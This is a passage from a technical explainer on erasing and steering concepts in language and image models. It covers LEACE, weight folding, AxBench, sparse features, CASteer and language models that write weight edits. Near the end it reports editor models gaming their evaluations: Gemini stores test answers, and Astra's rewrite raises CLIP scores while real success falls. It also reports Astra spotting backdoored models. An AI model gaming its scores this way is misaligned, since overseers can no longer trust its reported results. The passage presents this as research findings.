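Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the two classes have the same mean vector. For a convex loss, the average loss over several predictions is never lower than the loss of the average prediction. A linear classifier therefore does no better on the real texts than it would if every text's vector were replaced by the mean of its class. If the two means are equal, this replacement makes all the vectors identical, so the classifier gives every text the same output. If the means differ, a classifier that starts from the best constant can lower its cross-entropy loss by moving $w$ slightly in the direction of the difference.

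Equal means are the same thing as zero covariance between the vector and the label, because

$$\delta=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=P(Z=1)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

The vector $\delta$ points along the difference of means. An edit of the form $r(x)=Px+b$ changes the covariance to $P\delta$, so it erases the concept in this sense if and only if $P\delta=0$. The projection $I-uu^\top$ satisfies this condition when $u$ points along the difference of means, and so do many other matrices. Of all the edits that satisfy it, LEACE changes the vectors least, as measured by the average of $\lVert r(X)-X\rVert^2$.

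To find it, let $\mu$ be the mean of $X$ and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. Multiplying by $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$ *whitens* the vectors, which means that every direction then has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. The only whitened direction correlated with the label is $W\delta$. LEACE removes the component along it and undoes the whitening:

$$r(x)=x-W^{-1}\,\frac{(W\delta)(W\delta)^\top}{\lVert W\delta\rVert^2}\,W\,(x-\mu)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

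No smaller change would work. In the whitened space, we can choose perpendicular axes so that only the first coordinate, $Y_1$, correlates with $Z$. Each component of the original vector is a weighted sum of these coordinates plus a mean, $X_i=\mu_i+\sum_j c_{ij}Y_j$. An edit replaces the weights $c_{ij}$ with new weights $a_{ij}$. Since the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average squared change in component $i$ is $\sum_j(a_{ij}-c_{ij})^2$. Erasure requires only that $a_{i1}=0$, so the change is smallest when every other weight stays the same. This holds for each component separately, so the same edit is best regardless of how much each component counts toward the total.

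The result has the form of ROME's update applied to the identity matrix, with $\delta$ as the key, zero as its new value, and $\Sigma$ in place of ROME's $C$.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the formula with four equally likely points. The concept is present at $(1,2)$ and $(-1,0)$ and absent at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,-2)$. The class means are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so they differ only in the second component. Setting that component to zero erases the concept and moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE instead copies the first component into the second, which moves the points to $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, a mean squared distance of only 1. LEACE can keep the part of the second component that is predictable from the first because the first component is unrelated to the concept.

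The same points show why a probe's direction is a poor choice for removal. The second component minus the first is $1$ when the concept is present and $-1$ when it is absent, so a good probe would learn the direction $(-1,1)$. Projecting that direction out leaves class means of $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(-0.5,-0.5)$, and a second probe can use the remaining difference. An earlier method, INLP, handles this by repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction. When Belrose and colleagues used INLP to erase parts of speech from BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information. LEACE needed to remove 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of categories.

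After LEACE erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Erasing a concept throughout a language model takes one LEACE edit per layer. Belrose and colleagues fit these in order, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. When they erased parts of speech from LLaMA 7B, its prediction error on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing equally many random directions left it at 0.69, while an orthogonal projection that also guarantees linear guardedness raised it to 3.24. LEACE raised the error much more in Pythia 12B, from 0.62 to 3.20. A predictor based only on token frequencies would score 2.66, so the edits must have disrupted more than the model's use of grammatical categories. Parts of speech are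 also involved in nearly every word, and Belrose and colleagues leave tests on much narrower concepts to future work.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two sets of vectors can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that along some direction, texts about golf have the values $-2$ and $2$ and other texts have $-1$ and $1$. Both sets average zero, so LEACE would change nothing, yet squaring the values separates the sets perfectly. A cut-off at $1.5$ also classifies three of the four values correctly, which is possible because LEACE's guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about ranking scores. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could still use the information that remains.

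Belrose and colleagues chose linear erasure because it is tractable, and they cite evidence that networks encode many features linearly. They conjecture that no method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vectors could hold the information in encrypted form.

Information can also remain inside subgroups. Women's vectors might have a higher average than men's among nurses and a lower one among surgeons, so the difference disappears across the whole population. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts LEACE's overall guarantee with a stricter one that must hold within each class of the task. Information may have remained this way in the biography experiment. Before erasure, the classifier recognised men's and women's professions at different rates, with a typical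 gap of 0.198. Erasure reduced the gap to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised it to 0.158.

Several methods try to improve on LEACE. SPLINCE keeps the linear guarantee and also preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label. This can only make the edit larger, since LEACE already makes the smallest edit that gives the guarantee. Distributional erasure aims to make the vectors fully independent of the concept. d_model, a company that trains AI agents on interpretability problems, announced on the forum LessWrong that its agents had invented erasure algorithms that beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with equally small edits. The announcement is the company's own account of its product and gives no figures.

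### From a run-time change to new weights

Projecting out $u$ while the model runs has a simple permanent equivalent. The editor replaces every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

$$W'=(I-uu^\top)\,W$$

In GPT-J, the matrices to edit are the output matrix of each attention layer and the second matrix of each MLP layer (56 matrices in 28 blocks), plus the embedding matrix, where each token's vector $e_t$ becomes $e_t-(u\cdot e_t)u$. Any bias vectors the layers add need the same projection. The edit takes one pass over the weights and requires no data beyond what was used to find $u$.

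The edited model computes exactly what the original computes with the projection applied after every step. Both start from embeddings without a $u$ component. Suppose that the stream $h$ still has none when it reaches some layer, and that this layer would add $Wz$. The run-time program projects the sum, and the projection divides between the two terms:

$$(I-uu^\top)(h+Wz)=h+(I-uu^\top)Wz$$

The first term has no $u$ component, so removing $u$ leaves it unchanged. The second term is the edited matrix's output. Both models therefore pass the same vector to the next layer, which computes the same $z$ in both, and the same holds for every later layer.

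The argument depends on layers adding their outputs to a shared stream. If the layers combined their outputs with the stream nonlinearly, no change to the separate matrices would add up to a projection of the total. The argument also depends on editing every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding matrix, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues left unedited in PISCES.

The equivalence holds only if the edit uses the same $u$ at every layer, but a concept's direction can change with depth. An editor can remove several directions from every matrix, but this also removes more of the other information those directions carry. In models that rescale the components of a layer's output before adding it to the stream, the projection has to come after the rescaling. LEACE edits that differ between layers have to be built into the weights differently. Belrose and colleagues apply theirs to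 the stream just before it enters a block, so an editor could absorb them into the block's input matrices.

Steering is easy to make permanent, because adding $\alpha u$ at every position after a layer is the same as adding $\alpha u$ to that layer's bias. Researchers have also written vectors that represent whole tasks into MLP units.

A folded projection stops the layers from writing along $u$, but it doesn't change the weights that detect golf and compute facts about it. Brief training could plausibly cause the model to write along $u$ again, or to carry the same information along a different direction.

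### Steering against prompting and training

AxBench tests how well these directions work for 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. To measure detection, Wu and colleagues score texts by how strongly they match the direction, then calculate how often a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. To measure steering, they add the direction while the model answers ordinary instructions. A second language model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero. For each concept, they try 14 strengths on some of the instructions and test the best strength on the rest.

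The table shows averages over two layers of each model. LoReFT and LoRA train small additions to the model. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduce, trains a single vector for detection and steering together.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
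| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best by a wide margin, and the margin was wider on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger, while steering with the difference of means scored between 0.16 and 0.32 at every layer tested. Stronger steering always made the model worse at following the instruction.

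The probe has one of the best detection scores and the worst steering score in the table. The four-point example suggests why. The probe's direction there was $(-1,1)$, which is ideal for reading the concept because it cancels irrelevant variation. But the concept moves only the second component, so adding $(-1,1)$ also shifts the first, which has nothing to do with the concept. Similarly, choosing the autoencoder feature with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. As with causal tracing, finding where a concept is readable doesn't show where a change will work.

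Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the automatic labels of autoencoder features. They concede that these labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas, and they attribute part of the autoencoders' poor performance to this. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark was unfair to autoencoders. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label features, autoencoders came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench. That is a large improvement, although LoRA itself was well behind prompting in the original results. Relying on supervision also gives up some of the appeal of autoencoders, which was that they find concepts without it.

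AxBench measures only whether a method can add a concept. Removing one may be easier because projection doesn't require choosing a strength. Prompting is also a weaker alternative for removal because it can't take knowledge out of the weights.

### Removing sparse features from a language model

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, test removal directly. In one test, they train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. They then set the autoencoder's gender features to zero and test the classifier on biographies with all four combinations. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

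$$S=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rose from 60% to 80% and $A_{\text{best}}$ were 90%, the score would be two-thirds.

A second test checks specificity. Karvonen and colleagues train one classifier for each of several related classes, remove the features that matter most to one class, and compare the damage to its classifier with the damage to the others. This is a harder check than ConceptEdit's comparison with a randomly chosen concept.

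On both tests, removing up to 50 features from Gemma-2-2B worked better with two newer kinds of autoencoder, TopK and JumpReLU, than with the standard kind. On the gender test, the best autoencoders had between 20 and 100 features active at a time, and on average they reached 85% of their final score after a tenth of their training. Karvonen and colleagues raised the number of removed features until the autoencoders' scores separated, so the figure of 50 doesn't show how many directions a concept needs. Both tests measure what a linear classifier can read from the model's vectors, not whether the model stops writing about the concept.

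### Exchanging one word's direction for another's

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) choose directions by their effect on the model's output. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream at one layer alters that token's score at the same position and at later ones, then average over 1,000 prompts. This gives each token a vector at each layer, which they call a *J-lens vector*. Vocabulary projection skips the layers between the chosen layer and the output, which makes it less reliable in early layers.

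They add these vectors, project them out, or exchange two of them. For an exchange, let $V$ have the vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" as its columns. The program finds the amounts $c=V^{+}h$ of the two words in the stream, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, swaps the two numbers to get $\sigma(c)$, and writes the difference back:

$$h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

The part of $h$ perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, to think of a sport and then name it, the model answered "Soccer". When they applied the exchange at every position, it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, they tested only substitute words that started outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the substitute reached the top five in 88% of trials.

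They then compared these vectors with ordinary mean-difference vectors, which they computed by taking the activation for "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each mean-difference vector into a part made of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The first part accounted for 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5%. Most of a mean-difference vector may therefore contribute little to whether the model names the concept.

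Removing a concept's J-lens vector may not erase the concept. In another experiment, the model was asked to continue a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It chose an adjective, although "adjective" never appeared among the strongest J-lens vectors. The word appeared there only when the model was asked about the part of speech, so the model could use the property without the direction that goes with naming it. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts when the researchers suppressed the whole space of such vectors. An edit restricted to these directions might stop a model from saying "golf" but leave many facts about golf available, much as PISCES left answers that a model could still pick from a list. Each J-lens vector also stands for a single token, so the method must be extended to handle a name such as Harry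 Potter.

### The same operations in image models

In a diffusion model, each cross-attention layer adds its output to each image patch's vector, so a program can steer there too. Gaintseva, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, find a direction by generating pictures from pairs of prompts such as "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man". For each layer and denoising step, they average the cross-attention outputs over all patches and subtract the average without the style from the average with it. Adding these difference-of-means vectors introduces the style even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

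To remove a concept, CASteer subtracts it in proportion to how much each patch contains:

$$o'=o-\beta\,(u\cdot o)\,u$$

Here $o$ is the layer's output at one patch. Gaintseva and colleagues use the dot product for the same reason given in the golf example above. "An angry man" and "a furious man" express different amounts of anger, as do different parts of one picture, so subtracting a fixed amount would not suit them all. For a vector of length one, $\beta=1$ would be the plain projection. They use $\beta=2$, which replaces the concept with an equal amount of its opposite, a milder version of the reversals in PISCES and EMBER. Read literally, the formula would also introduce the concept into any patch whose output points away from it. The version published a year later (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2026) is described as removing concepts only from images where they appear.

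A pair of prompts that differ in "apple" and "pear" gives a vector for turning one into the other. In another example, a cat becomes a giraffe. Because CASteer measures the concept in the layer's output rather than in the prompt, it can also respond to indirect descriptions, which edits keyed to a name often miss. Gaintseva and colleagues give the example of "a mouse from a Disneyland", which should not produce Mickey after he is removed.

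CASteer can only partly be folded into the weights. The network uses the same weights at every denoising step, so they can't encode a different vector for each step. But Gaintseva and colleagues found that vectors from SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one step, also work at every step of the ordinary model. With one vector per layer, an editor could multiply each layer's output matrix by $I-2uu^\top$. An edit that depends on whether a patch contains the concept isn't linear, so it can't be folded into the matrix.

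SAeUron edits concepts using sparse features, whereas CASteer uses a mean difference. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, explains that SAeUron scores each feature by its share of the total activity on pictures of the concept minus its share on other pictures. It then rescales the top features wherever they are strong enough, usually to negative values. Choosing the number of features and the strength of the edit is slow because SAeUron generates and scores pictures for many combinations.

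Baker's own method, ESSI, avoids generating pictures during this search. It marks which patches of a picture contain the object, say a bird, and looks for the smallest set of features from which a linear classifier can tell these patches from the background almost as well as from all the features. It then picks the weakest edit after which a second classifier, trained on the raw activations, still recognises at most 5% of the bird patches it recognised before. Baker puts the saving at between 2,000 and 9,000 times less computation than some of the alternatives. The edit itself is

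$$h'=h-\sum_{f\in F_C}(z_f-\tilde z_f)\,w_f$$

where $F_C$ is the set of chosen features, $w_f$ is a feature's vector, and $z_f$ and $\tilde z_f$ are its strengths before and after rescaling. If the new strengths are zero, this is the removal formula from the golf example with several directions and with the encoder's strengths in place of dot products. Like EMBER, it subtracts only the change. The same features can add a bird to a picture of something else.

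ESSI edits one block of SDXL, and its classifier checks only that block. Baker warns that later blocks and the prompt can restore the concept. Similarly, after an edit to one layer of a language model, later layers can write the concept back into the residual stream, so removing it permanently requires editing every matrix that writes to the stream.

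## Weight edits written by another language model

In all the methods described so far, researchers designed the editing procedure in advance and a program carried it out. In *weight-space programming*, a strong language model inspects another network's weights, works out what to change and writes the new values, without gradient descent. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues introduced the term in the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026). The studies that followed are preprints and blog posts from the same month, and most have only a few runs per condition, so their results are provisional.

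### The first claims

Takehi and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI. They report that Astra could read a small network's weights and tell which simple game it played, and could write game-playing networks from scratch. They also asked it to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba, better at mathematics. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

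The small model had been failing mostly because it kept repeating the same few lines. According to Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, this caused 93% of its answers to reach the limit of 32,768 tokens without a result. While the model loops, its residual stream shifts in a consistent direction, and Astra edited two layers to push the opposite way. According to TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an online demonstration of the edited model, the edit subtracts one direction from the output weights of 64 units in layers 15 and 19. Each unit's output weights are an MLP vector with 1,024 components in this model, so editing 64 units in each of the two layers changes 131,072 weights, the reported total.

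The edit resembles steering, except that it acts only when the edited units fire. It reduced the share of answers that hit the token limit to 33.1%. It also raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 21.0% to 62.3%, presumably because the model had been looping on that test too.

Besides reading the weights, Astra could use a Python environment, practice problems from two maths training sets and up to 50 rounds of running the small model, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops and was used for comparison, Astra's edits raised the MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues conclude that such an edit can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has but can't add a new one.

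### What replications confirmed

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiments with small networks in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra wrote networks for the video game Breakout that scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original post. It did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it was not reproducing a network from its training data.

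The networks Astra wrote were compiled programs. One Breakout network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and two language models independently translated it into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra did much worse on handwritten digits, which are hard to recognise by simple rules. Its networks classified about 50% correctly, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit got 82% and a trained network got 97%. Concepts such as golf or Van Gogh's style are probably more like the digits than like Breakout.

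Reading weights also worked, but mostly through the first layer. In the game networks, each first-layer weight belongs to a known square of the board, so a person can get much of the same information from a simple heatmap. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games outside the original experiment, Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked.

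Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar limit with Claude Opus 5.5 and small image classifiers. One classifier sorted pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset of animals and vehicles. After Ahmed renumbered the classifier's outputs, Claude still worked out from the weights which ones belonged together. But it named the classes from memory, using the dataset's usual order, and so misidentified every pair it interpreted.

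Editing a concept in a model's weights requires knowing what those weights represent. Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could work this out by giving it the weights of two small language models, one of which had been tampered with so that it wrote gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared. Without running any code, Astra picked out the tampered model in all 10 runs when the tampering took place throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it took place afterwards. It never identified the trigger or the behaviour.

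Goworek and colleagues did not rerun the Qwen edit but cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke, who found that the gain comes from stopping the loops rather than from better mathematics, and that it shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) argues for separating what a model can do by reading weights from what it can do with code, which the Qwen edit used. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) also finds some of the original eight experiments stronger than others, but credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing the complete logs that make such checks possible.

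*WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark study, found that language models can write small control networks from scratch but lack the precision to repair a large language model without severe damage elsewhere.

### Writing a task into the weights

The original post didn't compare the Qwen edit with established methods for the same job. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) made such a comparison on six small tasks: giving opposites, capital cities, past tenses and French translations, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number. Qwen2.5-0.5B can do these tasks when the prompt contains 16 solved examples, but without examples it scores close to zero, usually because it copies the input.

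A stronger model, the editor, had to make the small model do the task with no examples in the prompt. The editor was given the small model's weights, the 16 examples and the exact format of the test prompts. It worked in Python and could run the small model at most 50 times, with up to 64 texts per run. The software rejected any code that used gradients.

The table shows the results for four editors. A run counts as finished if the editor ended it with an edit in place. Most unfinished runs ran out of turns, and the second-to-last column gives the scores for unfinished runs as the editor left them. Gemini had 150 turns and the other editors had 80.

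| Editor | Finished runs | Accuracy, finished runs (%) | Accuracy, all runs (%) | Weights changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 of 18 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 8,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 of 18 | 90.4 | 80.5 | 4,358,075 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 of 18 | 93.0 | 87.6 | 374,080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 18 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 545,664 |

The unedited model averaged 89.3% with the examples in its prompt, and a low-rank adapter trained on the same examples averaged 87.9%. Other kinds of fine-tuning scored between 86.5% and 88.2%. No difference between the finished edits and these methods was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. When unfinished runs are counted, Opus scores below every kind of fine-tuning, because training always finishes.

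The editors could also already do the tasks, which gave them an advantage over fine-tuning. In about half the runs they wrote extra examples, which in some cases covered up to 98% of the hidden test questions. When the rules allowed only the 16 examples, Astra's average fell to 81.0% and Gemini's to 85.8%. Fable scored 79.5% in a smaller test.

### What the editors wrote

The most recognisable edit treats MLP layers as key-value memories. An editor runs the small model with and without the examples, takes the residual-stream vector at the last prompt token each time, and subtracts the one without examples from the one with them. The difference is the *task vector* $v$, a direction that makes the model do the task. The editor then finds a key $k$ that matches the end of a prompt in the test format, and rewrites one MLP unit so that it adds $v$ when the key matches.

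In Qwen2.5, a unit's strength is the product of two numbers, each computed from its own row of input weights. The first passes through a function called silu, which is close to zero for large negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The editor sets both rows to $\alpha k$, where $\alpha$ is a large number, and sets the unit's MLP vector to $v/(\alpha\,\mathrm{silu}(\alpha))$. If $s=k\cdot x$ is the match between the key and the incoming vector, the unit adds

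$$\frac{s\,\mathrm{silu}(\alpha s)}{\mathrm{silu}(\alpha)}\;v$$

With a perfect match, $s=1$ and the unit adds exactly the task vector $v$. For weaker positive matches, it adds roughly $s^2v$, so a match of 0.1 adds about a hundredth of $v$. The unit therefore has almost no effect on ordinary text. Each unit takes three vectors of 896 numbers, or 2,688 weights.

Skianis and Likas found this construction in 32 of the 87 finished edits whose weights they examined. Another 17 changed only MLP vectors and kept the existing keys, and the remaining 38 changed token embeddings or other matrices. Larger edits were more likely to make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by *perplexity*, which is higher when predictions are worse. Perplexity rose by more than 5% in 5 of the 14 edits that changed more than 10 million weights, but in none of the 44 that changed fewer than 100,000.

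The key detects the prompt's format much more than the task. The edited units had a typical strength of 6.1 on their own task, 4.0 on the other five and zero on ordinary text. As a result, a differently worded prompt doesn't trigger the unit, which makes the edits fragile. On a test with question-and-answer wording, accuracy after Fable's edits fell to 13%, while the unedited model with examples in its prompt still reached 89%.

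Telling the editor in advance that four wordings would be scored raised average accuracy across those wordings from 32% to 78%, but lowered accuracy on the original wording from 93% to 84%. The typical edit also grew to 8.7 million weights. On five other wordings, the edited models averaged only 20.9%.

The six tasks are not concepts. The small model can already find the opposite of a word when given examples, so the edit only has to activate that ability. Erasing a concept such as golf, by contrast, requires removing knowledge, and questions about golf have no fixed format for a key to detect. Skianis and Likas did not test removal.

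An editor could adapt this construction to golf by replacing the format key with a key for golf and the task vector with a vector that counteracts golf. This would be close to a ROME edit, except that it would use its own unit and leave the rest of the matrix unchanged. But it would still need a key that matches golf in every wording, and ROME and MEMIT also had trouble with the key when they redefined concepts.

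### Concept edits in an image model

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on actual concept edits in *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* They chose 24 edits at random from TIMED, the benchmark published with TIME. One edit makes Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a green cat whenever a prompt mentions a cat, and another turns beds into bunk beds.

The language model writes a program that proposes up to eight directions in which to change the cross-attention matrices. A search procedure then chooses the final weights by trying 24 combinations of these directions and keeping the best, judged mainly by a CLIP score. To find out whether the program adds anything, Gao and colleagues compared it with an extended version of TIME that they wrote by hand and ran with the same search and protected prompts. They also compared it with a random search over ordinary closed-form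 edits.

Astra's program for the green cat is a variant of the least-squares edit. It writes 15 extra pairs of prompts, such as scenes with several cats, and 30 texts to preserve. It also builds a matrix $H$ whose columns are perpendicular directions that span the vectors of the empty prompt and of some words that the edit should leave alone. In outline, the update to each matrix $W_0$ is

$$\Delta=W_0\,RK^\top\big(KK^\top+M\big)^{-1}\,(I-HH^\top)$$

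Here $K$ holds the text vectors to edit, with their components along $H$ removed; $R$ holds the changes wanted in the text vectors; and $M$ covers the texts to preserve. The last factor is a projection, like those in AlphaEdit and SPEED, that keeps the update from affecting anything in $H$, including the empty prompt that every picture uses. Gao and colleagues had also given Astra the formula for TIME, so the program combines known parts. All 24 of Astra's first programs used a projection of this kind, and none of Claude Opus 5.5's did.

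Gao and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether each picture contained the subject and whether the whole image matched the new description. A picture counted as a success only if both answers were yes. The test included new scenes that another model wrote after all the edits were final. The table gives percentages. The "original prompt" and "new scenes" columns show success rates by this measure, the next two columns also cover the new scenes, and the last shows how often prompts about similar subjects were unaffected, as measured by CLIP.

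| Method | Original prompt | New scenes | Subject present | CLIP match | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, given the new description | 78.8 | 40.4 | 75.3 | 79.6 | – |
| TIME | 71.2 | 28.0 | 72.1 | 55.1 | 71.7 |
| UCE | 40.6 | 21.5 | 69.6 | 46.9 | 73.0 |
| UCE with protected prompts | 39.6 | 20.8 | 71.5 | 40.3 | 86.8 |
| Hand-written extension of TIME | 74.7 | 27.7 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 78.5 |
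| Random search | 75.0 | 32.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Astra, first program | 73.6 | 37.7 | 68.8 | 80.6 | 84.5 |
| Astra, rewritten | 73.3 | 28.0 | 60.8 | 86.8 | 78.2 |
| Opus, first program | 59.7 | 30.4 | 70.5 | 63.3 | 85.8 |
| Opus, rewritten | 74.3 | 30.8 | 61.9 | 80.9 | 80.3 |

TIME did better than UCE under this judge, with 71.2% against 40.6% on the original prompts and a smaller lead on new scenes. UCE had done better in the test on professions, where it could adjust its targets repeatedly. TIME may have led here because it edits every token of a phrase, whereas UCE edits only the last. Adding protected prompts to UCE spared similar subjects but did not make the edits more successful.

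Gao and colleagues preregistered a comparison using a method in which Opus writes a program, sees test pictures and rewrites it. The method showed no advantage over the hand-written extension, finishing 0.3 points behind on the original prompts and 6.0 behind on the benchmark's varied prompts.

Astra's first programs did better than the hand-written extension on new scenes (37.7% against 27.7%). This comparison was exploratory, and the difference isn't statistically significant after the strictest correction for the study's 288 comparisons. Six edits of people and brands accounted for 46% of the gain. On the benchmark's varied prompts, Astra's lead was only one point.

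### When the CLIP score misleads

The benchmark's CLIP score counts a picture as a success if it is closer to the new description than to the old one. A green room with no cat could pass for the green cat edit. Two people checked pictures that CLIP had accepted and found the subject missing in roughly 18% to 20% of them.

When Astra wrote a second program after seeing test pictures and scores, the CLIP score on new scenes rose by 6.2 points, but real success fell by 9.7 points, erasing the gain over the hand-written extension. The rewritten edits also scored higher on CLIP than the unedited model did when given the new description directly. The search already penalized edits that lost the subject, but it also used CLIP to measure that loss.

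Human-designed edits have the same problem. In a follow-up on 23 other edits of objects, an extended version of TIME beat the original by 21.4 points on CLIP, but the advantage disappeared when the subject also had to be present. Published CLIP scores for edits that should keep their subject, including TIME's own, may therefore overstate how well the edits work.

### Understanding or search

Ahmed points out that an edit which improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. By Barry's account, Astra spent about eight hours and 28 runs of the model on the Qwen edit, searching for which weights to change and by how much. Barry did the same job with a *linear program*, a standard method for finding the best values under linear constraints. It took a couple of solves of about a minute each and changed an eighth as many weights. The method suits the problem because, for given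 unit strengths, a layer's output depends linearly on its MLP vectors. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) proposes a general optimisation method that needs only forward passes through the model and no language model to write the edit.

But Barry's program starts from a diagnosis Astra had already made. Someone first had to notice the loops, find their direction in the residual stream and decide to counteract it. Willison reports Sean Goedecke's view that a human machine-learning researcher would take these steps.

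The word tasks also suggest that the editors did more than search blindly. When Skianis and Likas turned the editors' most common construction into a fixed script, it scored 84% on opposites and 90% on capitals but almost nothing on arithmetic, and averaged 59%. The editors did better because they tried something else when the construction failed. Gemini, which had to make a larger Qwen model give the length of a word, worked out the answer from the spelling of every token in the vocabulary and scored 100%, compared with 53% for a low-rank adapter.

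Much of the editors' skill is familiarity with published research. In 95 of 138 annotated runs, they used the term "task vector" or "function vector" without any hint from the instructions. Skianis and Likas conclude that the editors recognised and checked a known method instead of rediscovering it.

The image results are inconclusive. Astra's first programs beat random search by 5.6 points on new scenes, but the uncertainty range begins at zero. Gao and colleagues also added a version of Astra's projection to their hand-written method and saw no clear benefit, so the gain could come from the extra prompts Astra wrote. They mention one direct test of erasure, in a self-published article by Jalil Taghia, where a language model edits a diffusion model's weights to remove a style.

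The editors also readily exploited flaws in the scoring. When Skianis and Likas gave Gemini the test questions without answers, its edits for opposites, capitals and translations stored the answers one by one and scored at most 17% on other questions of the same kind. One of its arithmetic edits scored 100% but raised perplexity from 17 to 752,686. An editor asked to erase golf could likewise pass a narrow test without erasing the concept.

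## Which parts of an architecture an edit depends on

Stable Diffusion is easier to edit in closed form than an ordinary language model such as GPT-J. The two differ in what they produce, how they generate it and how they process the prompt, so comparing only these two can't show which difference makes editing easier. Newer models combine these features in other ways, which allows better comparisons.

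An edit could plausibly depend on four properties of the architecture. The first is a *required matrix*, a known linear map that the concept has to pass through, which lets an editor compute the new weights directly with least squares. The second is a *stable key*, a vector that represents the concept and stays nearly the same in every prompt and at every layer the editor changes. An edit may also need *no rebuilding*, so that nothing after the edited point can restore the concept from other information. The fourth is an *additive stream*, which lets an editor remove a direction from the model by removing it from everything the layers write.

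In early Stable Diffusion models, each cross-attention layer has a matrix that the prompt must pass through, and the key is fairly stable. A removed concept can still be rebuilt, as Shi and colleagues showed by making an edited model draw cats again without changing its weights or prompts. Ordinary language models have an additive stream and a fairly stable key for a name, but a concept such as golf can enter the stream at many points.

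### Image models with joint attention

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, a 12-billion-parameter image model, have no separate cross-attention layers. Their denoising networks are transformers that keep one vector for each image patch and one for each prompt token. Text and image have their own query, key and value matrices, but each block joins the results into one sequence and computes attention over all of it. In this *joint attention*, image patches attend to the text, as they do in cross-attention, and text tokens also attend to the image.

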